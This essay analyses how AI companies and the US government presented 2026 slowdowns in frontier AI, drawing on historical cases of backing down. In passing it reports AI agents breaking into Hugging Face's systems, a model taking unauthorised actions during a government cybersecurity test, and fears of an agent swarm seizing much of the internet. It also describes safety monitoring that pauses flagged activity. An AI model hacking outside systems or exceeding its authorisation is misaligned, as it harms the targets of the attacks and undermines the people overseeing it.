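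If this carries over to AI, an American official known for wanting to beat China could propose a joint slowdown more safely than one who had warned about AI for years. But hawks rarely want to make such proposals. A hawk who had publicly called a pause impossible would also have to take back a specific statement, whereas the presidents in the experiment had only a general reputation.

The Shoreham nuclear plant, which Ross and Staw studied in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993), shows that a new leader may change little. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966 at an expected cost of about $75 million. Design changes, labour disputes and stricter federal rules after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident raised the cost to more than $5 billion. In 1983 the surrounding county concluded that the area could not be evacuated safely in an emergency. Governor Mario Cuomo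 agreed, and federal regulators would not license the plant for full power without an acceptable evacuation plan.

William Catacosinos took over as chairman in 1984, when the company was close to bankruptcy. He suspended the dividend and cut staff, but kept trying to open the plant. It was almost finished, and abandoning it without compensation could have ruined the company. A newcomer would have seen the same figures, so his persistence is weak evidence of escalation.

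The project ended with an agreement that changed who paid for stopping. In February 1989 the company agreed to sell the plant for one dollar to the Long Island Power Authority, a public body that the state had created a few years earlier, which would dismantle it. In return, the state let the company raise its electricity prices, and the company could claim a large tax deduction. Shareholders approved the deal that summer. The plant had never run above 5% of full power when the Authority took over its licence in 1992.

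The agreement let the company's managers say that they had settled with the state, and let Cuomo say that he had closed a dangerous plant. Long Island's customers paid for it through some of the highest electricity prices in the country. Making it easier to stop does not ensure that people stop the right projects. Closing the plant may have been a mistake, since the billions were gone whether it opened or not, and federal regulators granted it a full-power licence two months after the agreement.

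A government could use the same method by taking over some of the computing contracts that make it expensive for an AI company to slow down. Taxpayers would bear the loss, and companies that expected a rescue would have less reason to sign cautious contracts.

### Who has to cooperate and who has to check

The methods differ in how much they need from a rival and in what somebody has to verify.

| Method | Must the other side cooperate? | Must someone verify? |
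|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal steps | Not at the start, but it must soon respond | Yes, each side must be able to see the other's steps |
| Outside authority | Yes, both must accept the authority and then its decision | Yes, if the decision sets limits that either side could secretly break |
| Contingent pledge | No, unless the condition concerns the rival's conduct | Yes, someone independent must judge whether the condition is met |
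| Different decision-maker | No | Not to stop, but a rival will want proof before it follows |

Large training runs are easier to hide than atmospheric nuclear tests, and in this respect are more like the underground tests that the 1963 test ban treaty left out because the two sides could not agree on inspections. An AI company that wanted to start a series of reciprocal steps would do best to choose ones that rivals can see, such as delaying a public release or letting in outside evaluators, even if a secret pause in training would do more for safety.

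A company could adopt a contingent pledge or appoint a new decision-maker immediately, without any rival's agreement, so these methods are the easiest to start. But they can only lower the penalty for backing down. A country that slowed down alone in the assurance game would still get a payoff of −4 if its rival kept racing, however well its leader explained the decision. DuPont was in a better position when it gave up CFCs in 1988, because the Montreal Protocol already committed the governments of most of its competitors to cutting production in half.

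## How slowdowns in frontier AI have been presented

Between July and November 2026, the leading AI companies and the American government announced several steps to slow frontier AI, or to make it safer without slowing it. None of them called these steps a retreat, and most of the announcements used methods of backing down that governments and firms had used before. The steps differ greatly in how much they slow development, which forecasters have tried to estimate.

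### Asking the government for the means to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI automates AI research, it could improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing that improvement. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours.

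The signatories were turning to an outside authority, much as a government does when it asks a court to settle a dispute. If Washington imposed a slowdown, no company would have to explain to investors why it had chosen to fall behind. The signatories risked very little, though, unlike a government that may lose in court. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" but promised nothing about their own companies' pace, so a company could endorse the statement and still keep its promise to be first.

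The statement did give each company some information about its rivals. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need a way to coordinate. In an assurance game, a rival's signature makes restraint slightly less risky. Amodei's signature matters more than most because, unlike most of the other signatories, he could order a slowdown.

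Critics accused the signatories of seeking regulation that would suit their employers, showing off their virtue and being naive about China. They also said the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could in theory stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found merit in all of these complaints. Schulman had partly anticipated the last, since he wanted companies to start designing a mechanism without waiting for the government. Within weeks, two companies had stopped some of their work, though not because of any agreed mechanism.

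### Pausing after an accident

In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Around the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It cited two incidents from late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

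OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a new reason for changing course and stopped short of a full halt. Giving a new reason protected presidents from audience costs in the experiment by Levy and colleagues. An accident that outsiders already know about is a better excuse than a private test result because the company cannot have invented it, but it can also make the company look incompetent, which may bring a penalty. Both companies asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review what had happened, so the public did not have to rely on the companies' own accounts.

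Anthropic also benefited from announcing its pause late, because customers and investors learned of it at the same time as a list of new safeguards, when it was too late to object to the lost weeks.

The pauses slowed development less than the word suggests, since most of the computing power that OpenAI freed went to its other models. The new safeguards may have a longer-lasting effect. OpenAI installed monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and automatically pauses the activity if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. This resembles a small contingent pledge that no executive has to carry out, although OpenAI still decides what counts as worrying and can switch the system off. Anthropic built a similar tool and said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

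A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, suggested that the pauses were a success for the July statement but added, "Next time let's do it proactively". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called them a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

### A word that rivals could share

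In his September essay, Amodei had to explain why he now favoured a slowdown, which he had thought pointless in 2023. He had asked then "what would you do with the extra time?", because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he wrote, they were good enough to study. His other two reasons were that AI had been speeding up AI research since roughly that summer, and that he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

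Gorbachev used this method in 1987, when he cited new reasons and gave up only part of his position. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that progress would still seem fast. He also promised that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". An investor who had backed Anthropic to lead, or an official who wanted America to win, could accept this without giving up anything.

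Anthropic took only one of his three steps on its own, giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The other two were limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, with their governments' help, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators do not slow anything themselves, but they could make a later slowdown believable by checking it from inside.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed the essay, but none of their endorsements committed anyone to a slower schedule. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and said OpenAI would give evaluators access too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz noted that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centres, so Musk had a commercial reason to be friendly. Hassabis had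 already said he would support a pause only if every competitor joined.

Support for pacing was easy to give partly because the word was vague. Two months later, Leicht (2026) observed in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that choosing how fast to go is more attractive than stopping, but "no one knows what that means" in practice. Leicht expected opponents to accuse supporters of wanting things they didn't want, and supporters to claim benefits that would never arrive. Ambiguity worked in the Hainan letter of 2001 because nobody had to keep interpreting it. But companies that agree to pace have to interpret the word with every new model, and each could honestly believe that it was pacing while a rival was not.

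Pachocki later proposed a more precise commitment, in which developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as the model improves. Like DuPont's promise about CFCs, this pledge is conditional and tied to the danger itself.

Pachocki listed several weaknesses of limiting pre-training perplexity, including the difficulty of comparing measurements between companies and the progress that models make after pre-training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the measure. For example, a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so stay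 within the limit. Larsen and colleagues still thought the proposal would be good, though worse than other ways of pacing.

### A delay that was not a pause

On 30 November Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. He wrote that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He did not cite an accident this time. In the same essay he called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

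These two statements are consistent, because one company can delay one model while the field continues. Amodei avoided the word "pause", but others used it. *Fortune* ran a headline about Anthropic hitting pause, and StanislavKrym (2026) titled a LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If Amodei hoped that avoiding the word would protect him from people who oppose pauses, he could not rely on others to avoid it too.

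Anthropic had more freedom because in February it had withdrawn its promise to pause. In November no pledge required the delay, so the company could present it as more than it was obliged to do and end it without breaking a promise.

Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days at first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei described the 14-day version as a small first step. He also called it an experiment, which makes dropping it easier to excuse, just as Altman's warning that OpenAI might miss its target dates made missing them easier to excuse.

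The essay in some ways resembles the first move in Osgood's plan, which uses small steps to invite the other side to reciprocate. The delay was publicly announced, limited and easy to reverse. OpenAI could have responded with a delay or waiting period of its own. Pachocki had proposed a perplexity limit by 2 December, but this was only a verbal response, because he wanted developers to adopt the limit together.

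Moving staff may be a bigger commitment than a 14-day wait. A company can end the wait with one decision, but people who have spent months on new projects are harder to move back. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that build and run its models, to work indefinitely on safety and security. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

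### What investors made of it

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on 30 November and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), a Korean report on the day's trading, reports a $190 billion gain in market value and the highest close since the listing.

However, the delay may have had little to do with the rise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq gained 1.45% that day and that Anthropic had already gained about 11% on the Friday, before the essay appeared. 정 suggests that investors trusted the company more after the announcement, but also that some were looking for a bargain, since the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Shares in several cybersecurity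 companies rose 8% to 12%, and investors may have taken the discovery as proof of the capability of Anthropic's models.

The rise in Anthropic's shares is better evidence that investors did not penalize the delay heavily than that they rewarded it. If the delay had cost the company 5% of its value, the other news would have had to raise the shares by about 22% to reach the same closing price, which is possible but unlikely. Investors may also have judged that six weeks would hardly affect profits, in which case their reaction is weak evidence of how they would treat a delay of a year.

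### Washington's agreements

When Trump hosted Xi for a state visit in September, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting serious AI incidents. None of the American government's steps that month involved a slowdown. Each leader could tell his public that he was managing the dangers while still competing. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei praised the hotline and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation.

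Trump remained reluctant to add guardrails, whereas Washington and Moscow followed their own 1963 hotline with a nuclear test ban within two months. A hotline can keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not show either country how fast the other is building AI, which each would need to know before slowing down.

When six companies signed the "morally binding" White House accord on 29 September, Trump compared it to a constitution and praised their "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu. Like the Hainan letter, the accord could be read in two ways. Sacks treated it as the end of the matter, while Amodei treated it as only a start. The accord vaguely mentions future "laws or regulations", which supports Amodei's reading but doesn't oblige anyone to pass them.

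The accord gave company leaders who had asked for rules something to sign, without requiring Trump to drop his opposition to binding rules. Its practical value is in the outside evaluators. In November Amodei cited the accord as support for placing them throughout the industry, so it may help spread a practice that would make later promises checkable, even though it has no legal force. But the signatories accepted no limit on how fast they could develop AI. On the day they signed, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more capable and independent, and *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems.

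That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", and asked Congress to write the new name into law. In practice the new name does not make a slowdown easier and is more useful to opponents of limits, because a proposal to ban superintelligence would sound like a proposal to ban every AI system the government uses. In theory, America could use the new name to say it has already reached the goal and can relax, much as Soviet officials redefined what the space race had been about.

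### How much time the steps would buy

In September Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. His November measures would gain far less time. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, estimates that the delay in pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stricter alternative, a cap on the share of computing power that a company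 can spend on making its AI more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining (Lifland) | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Other research continues |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | About 2 weeks, then about 4 | Full automation of AI research, then of nearly all office work | The wait applies throughout the period when AI speeds up AI research |
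| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | Superintelligence | Research continues with the best model already in use |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days | Superintelligence | As above |
| 60- to 90-day wait (Lifland) | About 2 months, then 3.5–5 | Full automation of AI research, then of nearly all office work | It starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement |
| 15% cap on computing power (Larsen and Dean) | About a year | The "intelligence explosion", when AI improves itself very rapidly | It starts in January 2027 |

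A waiting period delays research only a little per model because researchers keep working with the previous one. If they now work three times as fast as they would without AI, and a new model would raise this to 3.3 times, then during a 14-day wait they do 42 days' worth of unaided work instead of 46.2. Once they can use the new model, they make up the missing 4.2 days' worth in less than a day and a half. If the new model instead doubled their speed to six times, they would fall 42 days' worth behind and need a week to catch up. These delays add up over successive models, so in the estimates the total can exceed the length of a single wait.

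The pretraining delay happens only once, and researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. When training starts in January, it can presumably use what they have learned. In its review of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Ortutay. At that pace, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make about as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

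These estimates depend on the model behind them. Gould and Bostock's figures do not independently confirm Lifland's, since both come from the same group's work, and Lifland describes the uncertainty about the longer waits as high. If AI speeds up research less than the group expects, a wait gains even less time, but it is also less needed. The figure for the pretraining delay also leaves out Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work. That transfer could slow Anthropic's research more than the delay does, and nobody seems to have estimated its effect.

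### Too little, too much, or for the wrong people

Some critics say that pacing protects the companies already in front. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating economic power in Anthropic. Anthropic's head of public policy had called for a law that would let the government block unsafe models, and a large company can probably afford the required tests more easily than a small one. But the waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it slows the leader and not a company that is catching up.

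The 14-day wait leaves another advantage untouched, since the leader can study and use its newest model in private for months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the wait, but in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) he also proposes barring a company from using a model to build its successor until the public has been using it for at least 90 days. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models that month, so under Patel's rule it could not have used those models to build better ones either. The rule would thus turn a pause in releases into a pause in part of the company's research, slowing it much more than the 14-day wait would.

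Other critics consider the steps far too small. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing to 50 km/h. After the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He reckoned that if AI escaped control after six more generations of models, six waits of 14 days would delay this by only 84 days, even if research stopped during each wait. He objects most to Anthropic's unwillingness to adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. In his view, a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

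Amodei replies that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is a fair measure of what Anthropic might lose to a rival, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead, but Häggström is measuring the time gained before a catastrophe. The two measures are linked, because a delay that sets Anthropic's research back by only a few days also reduces its lead by less than six weeks. In that case, the company mainly gives up the chance to sell a better model sooner.

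Lifland supports the waiting period as practice for stronger limits and considers even the 14-day version "non-negligible". The accord and the hotline, by contrast, leave companies as free to speed up as before.

The most common objection in Washington is that any slowdown would give China the lead. If American models are 6 to 12 months ahead, a 60-day wait that set them back 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead, unless Chinese developers also waited. Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways, chiefly by restricting its access to chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, though he thinks Anthropic's idea of safety is woefully inadequate. But export controls may make a joint slowdown harder, because a Chinese leader who accepted limits on AI while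 Washington tightened those controls would look as if he had accepted containment.

Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so no slowdown that relies on the lead can be enough. He would have American companies pause their research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that they are serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei would use some of the lead to make AI safer at home, while Lifland would risk more of it for the chance of an agreement. Which plan is better depends on how long the safety work will take and whether China would respond to a pause by pausing too, and nobody has yet tried a pause large enough to find out.
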